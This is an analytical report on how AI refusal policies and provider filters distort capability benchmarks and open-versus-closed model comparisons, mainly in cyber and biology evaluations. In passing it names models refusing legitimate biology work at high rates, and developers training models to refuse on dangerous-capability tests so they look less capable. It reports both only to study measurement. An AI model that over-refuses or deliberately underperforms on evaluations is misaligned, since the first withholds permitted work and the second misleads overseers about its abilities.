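# How Differing Refusal Policies Distort Comparisons of AI Models and Capability Trends

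## What capability scores measure and how refusals enter them

Governments, researchers and AI companies compare AI models by testing them. A test gives a model a list of tasks, from exam questions to simulated break-ins on a computer network, and the share it completes is its capability score. People use these scores to decide which models need restricted access, to estimate how far one developer or country trails another, and to forecast how fast the field will move. Many models refuse some of the tasks. A refusal happens when a model or its provider declines a request on policy grounds, either in the model's answer or through an outside filter that blocks the request. Most tests record a refusal as a failure, so a low score can reflect either inability or refusal. The problem is worst in cybersecurity and biology, where tests of dangerous skills consist of the requests that safeguards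 are meant to stop.

In July 2026 an AI-driven intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and its staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber skills fall significantly short of those of the strongest closed US models.

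A benchmark built from that log could easily have ranked GLM-5.2 first. The ranking would have accurately reflected what Hugging Face could get from each model that week, but it would have been a poor guide to which model had more security knowledge.

### How a benchmark turns attempts into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare the results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, describes how a task represents a real-world ability, a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the ability. Construct validity is how well the score supports that claim. Hacking puzzles have high construct validity as a measure of hacking skill if skill determines the score. Refusals weaken construct validity because they can change the score without any change in skill.

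Cybench, for example, consists of 39 hacking puzzles from four cybersecurity competitions. Each puzzle hides a string of text, the "flag", that only a successful attack uncovers. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each puzzle three times per model, for 117 runs per model. A run scored 1 if the model submitted the right flag within three tries and 0 otherwise. They averaged the three runs of each puzzle, then averaged over the puzzles, so a puzzle solved in two of its three runs counted as two thirds of a solved puzzle.

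Refusals usually enter the score as zeros. In this set-up, the software stops a run at the first refusal it detects and grades whatever the model has produced by then, which is normally nothing. A run also scores 0 if it exhausts its budget or the provider's server fails. The grader checks only for a flag, so the reason a flag is missing doesn't affect the score.

Counting refusals as failures is defensible because a user who gets a refusal has not got the work done. If refusals were excluded, a model that declined everything except the easiest tasks could get a nearly perfect score. But the convention also produces odd results. By default, *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long-running work, counts a refusal as a failure even in the two risk categories where refusing is the safe response. It also reports a second set of scores that corrects for this.

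Other evaluators treat refusals differently. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), reran refused tasks and did not count the refusals as capability failures. Only 6 refusals occurred in 648 initial runs of the exploit-writing stages, so the choice hardly mattered there. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether biology tasks were safe to accept, and computed the pass rate only over runs that returned a valid decision. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on known software vulnerabilities, keeps refusals and runs that exhausted their budgets in the denominator. All of these choices are reasonable, but "success rates" from different benchmarks can be different fractions, and a reader who sees only the headline figure cannot tell.

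Refusal counts have their own measurement errors. Kassianik and colleagues flag a turn as a refusal if the provider returns a content-filter signal, or if the turn contains text, calls no tool and matches a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. They call the text detector a heuristic, and it could presumably flag a model that apologizes for failing a task and miss one that makes a token effort and submits junk. Saebo and colleagues told models to print a fixed marker when declining for safety reasons and only then. They also read the transcripts that ended with no submission, no recorded refusal and no exhausted budget. Wintermute and colleagues had a second language model read the whole record of each run and label the refusals.

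A refusal also does not always mean that the model did no work. Saebo and colleagues found 12 refused runs in which the model had left a working attack or demonstration in its workspace before refusing.

### Two layers of safeguards

Refusals come from model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are the tendency to refuse that developers train into a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a provider runs around the model. These classifiers are smaller programs that flag requests or answers that look dangerous.

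The layers act in sequence, so if a provider's filter blocks a request on arrival, testers can't tell whether the model would have declined it. Wintermute and colleagues therefore record "API refusals" (the provider's filter blocked the request) separately from "model refusals" (the model declined in its own words). Saebo and colleagues make the same distinction. In their runs, provider filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the refusals by closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's or a partner's service. On present evidence, then, a closed model's refusals in a cyber test come mostly from the service and only slightly from the trained model.

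In a fallback, the provider passes a flagged request to another model, usually an older or weaker one, instead of returning an error. When Anthropic's service passed a request from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, Saebo and colleagues stopped the run and logged a refusal. An evaluator without such a rule would credit the newer model with the older one's answers, and the score would reflect a mix of the two.

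An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The download contains only the weights, so it includes the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones, which are software on the developer's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor usage, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that no central point remains from which to observe use, and that the developer cannot take the model back.

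Refusal training stays with a model when its weights are released, but it is often easy to reverse for anyone who holds them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Open-weight models can also have an outer layer of filtering, because many people use them through hosting companies, which can add their own filters. Saebo and colleagues tested the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro through a host, and all ten of its refusals came from the host's content filter. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's service or another host may give different results. Evaluators can choose whether to test an open-weight model with an outer layer, but the provider makes that choice for a closed model unless it grants them special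 access.

### Three scores for one model

Psychologists who study testing have long distinguished what a person can do from how the person performs on a particular test. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and claims only that its scores reflect observed performance, not underlying competence. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities from propensities. A capability is a hidden property of a system that explains its success across tasks, and more of it always helps. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, and either too much or too little of it can cause failure. They give the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do badly on a persuasion test even though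 nothing is wrong with its abilities. They also criticize existing tests of propensities for often confusing them with capability or refusal mechanisms.

For refusals, the distinction yields three scores. Suppose a model faces N tasks, refuses R of them and solves S.

| Score | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | Success rate if the model attempted all N tasks; nobody can observe it directly while R is above zero | What could the model do? |
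| Score as deployed | S / N, on the public version | What can a user get today? |
| Conditional score | S / (N − R) | How good is the model when it tries? |

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model refuses 40 and solves 45. Its score as deployed is 45%, and its conditional score is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Its latent capability lies somewhere between 45%, if it would have failed every task it refused, and 85%, if it would have solved them all. The width of that range is always R / N, the refusal rate. At a refusal rate of 2%, the three scores nearly coincide and the choice between them matters little, but at 40% the choice largely determines the result.

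The score as deployed equals the conditional score multiplied by the share of tasks attempted (here 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45). Either factor can therefore change the deployed score, and readers cannot tell from that score alone which one did.

The three scores have different uses. During an attack, Hugging Face's staff needed the as-deployed score. A government worried about stolen weights, or about what an open-weight model could do with its refusal training removed, needs to know the latent capability. The conditional score is mostly useful as a rough stand-in for latent capability when nobody can remove the refusals.

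The conditional score is a risky stand-in for the latent one because the two match only if the tasks a model refuses are about as hard for it as the ones it attempts, and models don't refuse tasks at random. *CyberDualEval* splits each vulnerability into three tasks: explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Five of its seven closed models refused every task of the last two kinds, so their conditional scores measure only how well they explain flaws. If attacks are harder than explanations, as one would expect, these scores overstate the models' capability. The direction of the bias is harder to predict in biology, where Wintermute and colleagues conclude that filters react to surface wording, because a task full of alarming words may be quite easy.

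The alternative is to remove refusals before testing, which CAISI did in part for its assessment. To measure maximal capabilities, it tested versions of three closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled. To test the safeguards themselves, it used closed models as the public gets them. The assessment therefore reports results close to latent capability alongside results as deployed, sometimes for the same model. The capability scores may still understate latent capability, because CAISI left model-level safeguards active throughout and any refusal that came from training would have lowered a score.

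CAISI also uses the phrase "latent capability" in a narrower, statistical sense. To combine many benchmarks into one number, it uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ equals δ, the probability is one half. The table has no separate entry for refusals. If an evaluator records them as failures, they lower θ exactly as wrong answers do. Among models that face the same tasks, θ depends only on how many tasks each one solved, so declining an easy task lowers it as much as failing a hard one. If many models decline a task, the estimated difficulty of that task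 also rises.

### Why refusal policy is a confound

A confound is a factor that varies along with the one being studied, so an observer can mistake its effect for the other's. If patients who take a new drug are also younger than those who do not, they may recover faster because of their age, and a careless analyst will credit the drug.

Refusals vary systematically with a model's openness, developer and release date, so testing more models won't average out their effect as it would much of the effect of random noise. A downloaded model has no provider's filter around it, and Saebo and colleagues found that their three open-weight models rarely refused, while most of the closed ones refused a great deal. Across the 16 combinations of model and agent software that Wintermute and colleagues tested, refusal rates on legitimate biology tasks ran from 7% to 74%, and they see no consensus among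 providers about how much research value to give up for safety. Saebo and colleagues also found that newer models stopped much sooner than earlier ones in the same product lines, and they suggest that providers gave the earlier generations more permissive filters.

Filters can be stricter on more capable models. Kassianik and colleagues observed that top models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had strong guardrails on offensive tasks, and that Sol's smaller siblings had weaker ones. This makes sense as policy, since a more capable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. But it means that tests may understate the most capable models' abilities the most, so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one.

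A model's name does not determine its refusal policy. Kassianik and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.6 models before and after OpenAI verified their account. The scores changed considerably, though the researchers do not attribute the whole difference to the verification.

Openness, developer and release date are also the variables people most often use to compare models. Comparing open-weight with closed models means comparing systems with few filters to systems with many. Every estimate of lag, the number of months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches, relies on this comparison. Comparisons between developers reflect differences in company policy, and comparisons between countries can reflect differences in openness as well. In CAISI's table of benchmark results, the Chinese models are all open-weight and the American ones are all closed,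 so nationality, openness and refusal policy change together. In a comparison of successive versions of one model, a stricter filter on the newest version can look like a loss of skill or the end of a trend.

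## How unequal refusal rates reorder models

Let r be the share of tasks a model refuses and c its conditional score. When a test counts refusals as failures,

observed score = (1 − r) × c.

In a hypothetical comparison, a closed model solves 60% of the tasks it attempts but refuses half of the test. If refusals count as failures, it scores 0.5 × 60% = 30%. An open-weight model solves 40% of the tasks it attempts and refuses none, so it scores 40%. The closed model scores 10 points lower overall, even though its success rate on attempted tasks is 20 points higher.

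### When two models swap places

Suppose model 1 has a higher conditional score than model 2. Model 2 still ranks above it whenever (1 − r₁) × c₁ < (1 − r₂) × c₂, which is the same as

(1 − r₁) / (1 − r₂) < c₂ / c₁.

If both models refuse at the same rate, the left side is 1 and they never swap places, however high that rate is. If model 2 refuses nothing, the condition becomes r₁ > 1 − c₂ / c₁. For the invented pair, the threshold is 1 − 40/60 = 1/3, so the closed model loses its lead once it refuses more than a third of the tasks.

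This threshold shrinks as the models get closer. If they solve 60% and 57% of the tasks they attempt, a refusal rate just above 5% is enough to swap them. Refusals are therefore unlikely to put a very weak model above a very strong one, but they can easily reorder the models at the top of a leaderboard.

The *CyberDualEval* results show this kind of swap. Saebo and colleagues graded each vulnerability by how much work would remain to turn a minimal demonstration of it into a real attack, and they reported success on "safe" tasks under several cut-offs between safe and risky. Under the strictest cut-off, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 66.2% to 63.1%. Their main cut-off adds 17 demonstration tasks to the 222 gradable tasks already counted. Opus 5.5 refused every demonstration task, so it scored zero on those 17 and finished behind DeepSeek and the two other open-weight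 models.

### Why the conditional score does not repair the ranking

An obvious fix is to drop the refused tasks and compare conditional scores. For the invented pair this gives 60% against 40%, which looks right. But it only works if each model refuses a random sample of the tasks. Here is a second invented test, with 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones:

| Model | Would solve, easy tasks | Would solve, hard tasks | Latent capability | Conditional score |
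|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, attempts everything | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Y, refuses every hard task | 70% | 20% | 45% | 70% |

Y is worse than X on both kinds of task, but its conditional score is 10 points higher because it attempted only the easy half of the test.

If Y had refused the easy half instead, its conditional score would have been 20%, far below its latent capability. So the direction of the bias depends on which tasks a model refuses, and this is hard to guess. Saebo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk demonstration tasks and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Dangerous tasks are also not always difficult, since some of the most dangerous demonstrations exploit simple flaws.

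Refusal rates can also differ sharply between parts of one benchmark, so it is unsafe to combine figures from different parts. Opus 5.5 complied with 37.6% of all the safe requests in *CyberDualEval* and succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted. Multiplying the two gives about 29%, but it scored 66.2% under the strict cut-off. This is probably because the success rates come only from tasks whose answers the researchers can check automatically, and Opus 5.5 seems to have refused far fewer of those.

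Statisticians have studied the same problem in classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that can abstain when unsure. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines a classifier's "counterfactual score" as the score it would get if it could not abstain, which is the same as its latent capability. The researchers note that the conditional score represents this quantity only if the missing answers are a uniformly random subset of all answers, which they call unrealistic.

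Their examples show how far off the conditional score can be. In a simulation, two classifiers abstained on inputs near the line where their answers change. Their true accuracies were 86% and 74%, but their conditional scores were 86% and 81%, so a 12-point gap looked like a 5-point gap. In a test on real images, both classifiers used the same underlying predictor and differed only in how confident they had to be before answering. The more cautious one's answer rate was 20 percentage points lower, and its conditional score was 0.06 higher on the test's accuracy measure, even though its predictions were no better.

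### What the scores leave undecided

Without assumptions about the refused tasks, we can tell from a test only that latent capability lies between S, the observed score, and S + r. For the invented closed model, the range is 30% to 80%. The open-weight model refused nothing, so its latent capability on this test is 40%. Since 40% is inside the closed model's range, we can't tell from this test which model is more capable.

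The closed model trails by 10 points and refused 50% of the test, so it would come out ahead if it could solve more than 10/50, or 20%, of the tasks it refused. It solved 60% of the tasks it attempted, so most people would bet that it could. That bet is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about the refused tasks. Even if everyone agreed that the refused tasks are at least as hard as the others, the top of the closed model's possible score range would only fall from 80% to 60%, and either model could still be ahead.

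The order is certain only if one model's worst case beats the other's best case, i.e. if S₁ > S₂ + r₂. If the closed model had refused 10% of the tasks instead of half, it would have scored 54% and won regardless of how the refused tasks would have turned out. If the second-place model refuses 40% of the tasks, the leader must be ahead by more than 40 points for the bounds alone to confirm its lead. These bounds account only for refusals, not for run-to-run noise.

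### Repeated attempts and refusals midway

Running a test several times can shrink the gap that refusals leave, if the refusals are partly random. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of refusing each task, independently on each try, while a provider's filter always blocks another model on the same 30% of tasks. Both have about the same refusal rate in a single run. The chance that the first model refuses a given task five times in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so after five runs it has attempted almost every task, while the second model is still missing 30% of the test.

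Repeating runs helps only if the evaluator replaces refused runs with new ones or takes the best run. Kassianik and colleagues averaged three runs of each Cybench puzzle. With averaging, a 30% chance of refusing lowers the expected score by 30%, however many runs are averaged.

Models seem to refuse some prompts consistently and others only some of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 876 harmful prompts. Each prompt ran under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). The model made the same decision all 20 times on 68% of the prompts and changed its decision at least once on the other 32%. Most of those changed only occasionally, and 14.3% of all prompts were substantially unstable. A second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.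 With a different judge, the share of prompts with at least one change fell to 27.3%, so some of the measured instability depends on the judge. It is clearly wrong to treat tries as independent here, because retries would help on a minority of prompts and do little for the rest.

The experiment tested refusals that come from training, but provider filters can be much more rigid. Five closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused all 860 requests for a demonstration or a working attack. Saebo and colleagues ran each task only once, so they couldn't measure how much results on the same task vary between tries. But if each request had even a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of all 860 being refused would be about 0.02%, so retrying would hardly have helped.

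On long tasks, a model can refuse after doing much of the work. In *CyberDualEval*, 863 of the 865 refusals by GPT-6 Astra came immediately, while Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) before it refused. One of CAISI's safeguard tests accounts for late refusals by measuring how many messages a model completes, out of a maximum of 300, before it stops helping to develop an attack.

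A small chance of refusal at each step adds up over a long task. A model with a 1% chance of refusing at each step gets through a 50-step task without a refusal about 61% of the time, and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. Even with five fresh starts on the 300-step task, it has only a 22% chance of completing at least one run without a refusal. So on a long enough task, random refusals can act almost like a fixed block. This hurts the strongest models most, since weaker models would have failed the long tasks anyway.

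The formula (1 − r) × c assumes that a refused task earns nothing, so it also fails when a model refuses midway through a task that gives partial credit. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on a browser component, CAISI counts how many of 16 intermediate capabilities the model reaches on each vulnerability, so a model that refuses halfway keeps the credit it has earned. It would score zero on a test that checks only the final answer.

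Random refusals also let an evaluator estimate latent capability from the attempted tasks alone. Choe and colleagues prove that this is possible when every input has some chance of getting an answer and when, for a given input, whether the classifier abstains is unrelated to whether its answer would have been right. Their method uses the answered inputs to predict the score on every input. It then corrects the prediction using the answered inputs, weighting each by one over its chance of getting an answer, so an input with a one-in-four chance counts four times. In their simulation, when flexible models supplied the predictions, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two classifiers about 95% of the time.

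This may not apply to AI models that refuse, because both conditions look doubtful there. A fixed block gives some tasks no chance of an answer. And if a filter checks the model's work during a run, a run that is about to succeed may be more likely to trigger it than one that is failing. The 12 refused runs that left a working attack or demonstration behind suggest that this can happen. A classifier, by contrast, has no access to the right answer before it abstains, so it meets the second condition automatically as long as the test data were not part of its training.

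### How refusals bend an IRT scale

Evaluators who combine many benchmarks often use item response theory, and refusals affect its results in less visible ways. In the one-parameter model, p = σ(θ − δ), the gap θ − δ between ability and difficulty is the logarithm of the odds of success, where the odds are p / (1 − p). CAISI displays abilities on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds, so a gap of 200 points multiplies the odds by about three. On that scale the formula becomes

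p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

A model that would solve 50% of a set of equally difficult tasks has odds of 1, so its ability equals the difficulty of the tasks. If it refuses 30% of them and the refusals count as failures, its score falls to 35% and its odds fall to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. The base-10 logarithm of 0.54 is about −0.27, and multiplying by 400 gives a loss of about 108 points. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI gave the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±28. The 108-point loss is almost four times that margin.

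The same refusal rate costs a strong model more points than a weak one:

| Success rate if it attempted everything | Score after refusing 30% of tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 68 |
| 50% | 35% | 108 |
| 75% | 52.5% | 173 |
| 90% | 63% | 289 |

This happens because the scale measures odds. Going from 90% to 63% cuts the odds by a factor of more than five, while going from 10% to 7% cuts them by about a third. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the losses are larger than in the table, because the overall score rises more slowly with ability, so a given drop in score corresponds to a bigger drop in θ.

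Refusals also distort the difficulty estimates. Suppose ten equally able models take two tests, A and B, whose tasks are equally hard. Each solves half of the tasks in test A. On test B, each refuses 30% of the tasks and solves half of the rest, so each scores 35%. An IRT fit that counts refusals as failures will rate test B's tasks 108 points harder than test A's.

If every model takes both tests, this does little harm to models that refuse nothing, because the fit ranks models by how many tasks they solved. But it can distort their ability estimates when some models take only one test. For example, two equally able new models might refuse nothing and each take a different test. If one solves half of test A and the other solves half of test B, the second gets an ability estimate 108 points higher, entirely because refusals by other models make test B look harder.

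Gaps in the data also cause the opposite error. An evaluator can use an IRT fit to predict a model's score on tasks it never took from its ability and the tasks' difficulties. If other models' refusals have inflated those difficulties, the predicted score will be too low. CAISI's tables have gaps. It filled in DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a set of 285 hacking challenges from a subset of them, and its July table has no ExploitBench score for that model. For the July tests, CAISI switched off the outer filters on three closed models, which should remove most of this distortion wherever those models supplied the data.

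### What school testing has learned about skipped questions

Psychometricians have argued for decades about test-takers who leave questions blank. They sort missing answers into three types, which *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* defines formally. Answers are missing completely at random if the pattern of gaps is unrelated to any answer, seen or unseen. They are missing at random if the pattern depends only on answers the examiner can see. They are missing not at random if the pattern depends on the hidden answers, and ignoring the blanks then biases the result.

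PISA, the international school test that ranks countries, counted all unanswered questions as wrong until 2012, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. Since 2015, it has treated questions that a student did not reach as if they had not been asked, while still counting skipped questions as wrong.

Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, simulated both extremes with 1,500 students, 20 questions and 10% of the answers missing. In one scenario, whether a student skipped a question was unrelated to whether they would have got it right, once ability and a general tendency to answer were taken into account. Scoring the blanks as wrong made the estimated average 0.139 standard deviations too low, while ignoring them made it 0.037 too high. In the other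 scenario, students skipped only questions they would have got wrong. Scoring the blanks as wrong was then correct, and ignoring them made the average 0.159 too high.

He also tested the more flexible Mislevy-Wu model, in which the chance of answering depends on the student's tendency to respond, the question, and whether the student would have got it right. Both conventions are special cases of this model. On the PISA 2018 mathematics results from 45 countries, it fitted best in 44. The choice of method also changed countries' rankings. Across 11 methods, Ireland ranked anywhere from 15th to 23rd, although its students left only 5.8% of the answers blank. Sweden, where 12.7% were missing, averaged 491.8 points when blanks counted as wrong and 501.3 when the analysis ignored them. Refusal rates in AI tests run much higher, up to 74% in the biology tests by Wintermute and colleagues.

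In 35 of the 45 countries, scoring blanks as wrong fitted the PISA data better than ignoring them after allowing for each student's tendency to answer. This result doesn't justify scoring AI policy refusals as wrong. Students tended to skip questions they couldn't answer, especially those requiring a written answer, so a blank was evidence that the student didn't know the answer. A model that refuses on policy grounds does so because of what the task is about, so its refusal is much weaker evidence that it would have failed.

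Robitzsch's practical objection to ignoring blanks does apply to ignoring refusals. A country could raise its average by telling students to skip whatever they can't solve, and a developer could raise a model's conditional score by training it to decline hard tasks. If refusals count as failures, a developer may instead be tempted to train a model to refuse tasks on tests of dangerous skills, since it would then look less capable and so easier to release.

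AI evaluators could also copy a compromise from school testing. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* describes how large surveys such as PISA often estimate each question's difficulty from the observed answers only, then score blanks as zero when estimating students' abilities. In the two-test example, this method would rate tests A and B as equally hard and give the two newcomers equal ability estimates. The ten refusing models would still lose points for their refusals, so their estimates would describe the models as deployed, and their latent capability would remain unknown.

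Statistical work on AI evaluation has started to deal with missing answers, but mostly under convenient assumptions. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) assumes that answers are missing at random. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) name safety refusals as one source of gaps. They simulate all three types of missing data in a two-parameter IRT model, which also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. When the gaps were not random, a standard IRT package in R failed to produce estimates, even in the milder cases, but their new method still recovered the order of the models well.

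Qu and colleagues simulated non-random gaps by hiding every wrong answer on some of the tasks and leaving all the right answers in place. Policy refusals hide right answers too, and the main worry in comparing AI models is that the strongest ones have the most right answers hidden. The simulation doesn't cover that case, so its result is less reassuring than it sounds.

A simpler approach is to rerun the analysis under different treatments of refusals and see whether the conclusion holds. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and unreadable answers from its main analysis, reports how many there were, and then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that question. This makes sense for a survey of values, but on a capability test it would mean assuming that the refusing model performs like the majority. The natural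 reruns for a capability test count all refused tasks first as failures and then as successes, which gives a range from S to S + r.

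## Open-weight and closed models on the same cyber tasks

Saebo and colleagues ran three open-weight and seven closed models on identical cyber tasks and recorded refusals separately from successes. The open-weight models led in successfully helping with risky requests, largely because most of the closed models refused to help at all.

### How the tasks and the checks work

The researchers took 430 known software vulnerabilities from four public collections. Vulhub, a collection of ready-to-run vulnerable web applications and services, supplied 207; Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks, supplied 135; CyberGym, a benchmark of memory errors in real software, supplied 74; and Cybench supplied 14. The researchers turned each vulnerability into three requests, 1,290 in all, and ran each in a fresh session so that refusing one did not stop the others from running.

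For the explanation request, the model gets the source code and has to find and explain a flaw. For the demonstration request, it also gets a description of the flaw and has to build a proof of concept, a minimal input or procedure that triggers the flaw. For the attack request, it gets the same materials but has to achieve an intruder's goal, such as running code on the target. The researchers illustrate the difference with a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. The explanation is that poor error handling lets the program write outside its memory, the demonstration makes PHP crash, and a published attack gives the attacker remote control of the server.

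The benchmark counts all requests for explanations as safe and all requests for attacks as risky. Demonstrations can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 (it only shows that the bug is reachable) to 4 (it does the damage itself, or needs only trivial changes to do so). With the main cut-off between 2 and 3, the benchmark has 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. The ratings are rough. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and fell on the same side of the cut-off 82.4% of the time. But the ratings seem to track danger. When the researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working demonstrations rated 4 and asked for full attacks, it succeeded on 26 of 27, compared with 15 of 27 without them.

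The researchers could automatically check success for 401 of the 1,290 requests: 190 explanations, 125 demonstrations and 86 attacks. For an explanation, the model reports the type of flaw, the file and the lines, and a program compares the report with a hidden answer. The program also accepts other flaws in the same files if the researchers have verified them independently. For most demonstrations and attacks, the researchers save what the model built and run it against two fresh copies of the target, one vulnerable and one patched. The result counts only if it works on the vulnerable copy and fails on the patched one, so a model gets no credit for an unrelated crash that affects both. Where the target is a running service, they usually plant a new random secret each time and require the model's script to retrieve it. For flaws in an operating system's core, they collect the evidence from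 outside the model's program, so the program cannot fake a success through what it prints.

### Five services refused every demonstration and attack

The seven closed models refused 5,614 of 9,030 requests (62%). The three open-weight models refused 15 of 3,870 (0.4%). The table gives success rates on the 162 risky requests that the researchers could check, with refusals counted as failures. Some counts are calculated from published percentages.

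| Model | Demonstration requests refused, of 430 | Success on checkable risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | at most 10 each | 59.3% to 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41 | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 353 | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | 430 each | 0% |

The zeros in the last row result from the services refusing every request, so the models' underlying success rate at attacks could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

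Refusals this uniform across risk ratings seem to result from a rule about the type of request. A service that explained every flaw and built nothing would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests, or 73.3%. GPT-6 Astra came close, at 72.4%, because it refused only five explanations. Opus 5.5 accepted 37.6%, the lowest share of the five models.

Almost all of these refusals came from provider filters and fallbacks, but the models might have refused some of the requests without them. Saebo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra 50 of the tasks twice, once with a fresh session for each request and once with a single session that carried over from the explanation to the attack. In the carried-over sessions, the provider's filter stopped 35 requests instead of 43, but the model itself refused 6 instead of 1, so total refusals only fell from 44 to 41. With one run of 50 tasks this could be chance, but it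 suggests that the two layers overlap and that some refusals would remain if the filter were removed.

### What the closed models did when they accepted

The safe requests are more informative, because every model attempted some of them. At the main cut-off, 239 safe requests have an automatic check, made up of the 190 explanations and 49 demonstrations. Opus 5.5 solved 147 of these despite refusing all 49 demonstrations, while the three open-weight models solved between 148 and 163. Opus 5.5 would have outscored the lowest-scoring open-weight model by solving two of the demonstrations it refused, and all three by solving 17.

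Opus 5.5 solved 147 of the 190 explanation requests, or 77%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 140 of 222 requests, which included the same 190 explanations and the 32 lowest-risk demonstrations. Even if all 140 successes were explanations, DeepSeek would have solved 74% of them. The closed model therefore did better on the explanations, but its lead could be as small as seven tasks, which a second run could plausibly erase.

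As the previous section explained, Opus 5.5 seems to have refused far fewer of the checkable requests than of the rest, so its compliance and success rates can't be multiplied. Its compliance rate of 37.6% means that it accepted about 221 explanation requests. Its 147 successes were 78.1% of the checkable requests it accepted, so it must have accepted about 188 of the 190 checkable requests. That leaves roughly 33 accepted out of the other 240. Opus 5.5 therefore refused about 1% of the checkable explanation requests and about 86% of the others.

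There are at least two possible reasons. For the checkable explanations, the researchers pointed the model to particular files and asked for a structured answer, while the other requests were more open-ended. The mix of software also differs, since 180 of the 240 uncheckable explanations concern Vulhub's web applications and services, compared with only 27 of the checkable ones. The published figures aren't enough to separate these two possible causes, but either way the checkable part is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. The researchers chose the checkable tasks for feasibility rather than at random, and that part has a smaller share of vulnerabilities rated 4 than the full benchmark (30.4% against 44.9%).

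### Whether the design could explain the gap

The models ran in different harnesses, the agent programs that pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, each made by the models' own developer. The open-weight models ran in a general-purpose agent from Inspect, an evaluation toolkit.

The agent software a model runs in can greatly affect its score. *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), by Xuanwu Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, lists two scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on the full CyberGym benchmark: 84.0% in Tencent's own agent software and 68.7% in Claude Code. Upgrading the model to GLM-5.2 added 0.8 points. The comparison is imperfect, because the lower score is attributed to Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu, and Tencent has an interest in its own product. Still, the 15-point difference is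 larger than many of the gaps between models on leaderboards.

The different harnesses in *CyberDualEval* probably favoured the closed models, if any, because developers can tune a harness to their own model. Reasoning settings may have worked the other way. Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and *CyberDualEval* used each provider's default, which was "medium" for the GPT models and Opus 5.5, "high" for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek, and the maximum for GLM 5.3. Defaults are a fair way to measure what a typical user gets, but they make it harder to say which model is more skilled. Neither difference can explain the zeros, because a better harness or more reasoning can't help with a request that a filter blocks on arrival.

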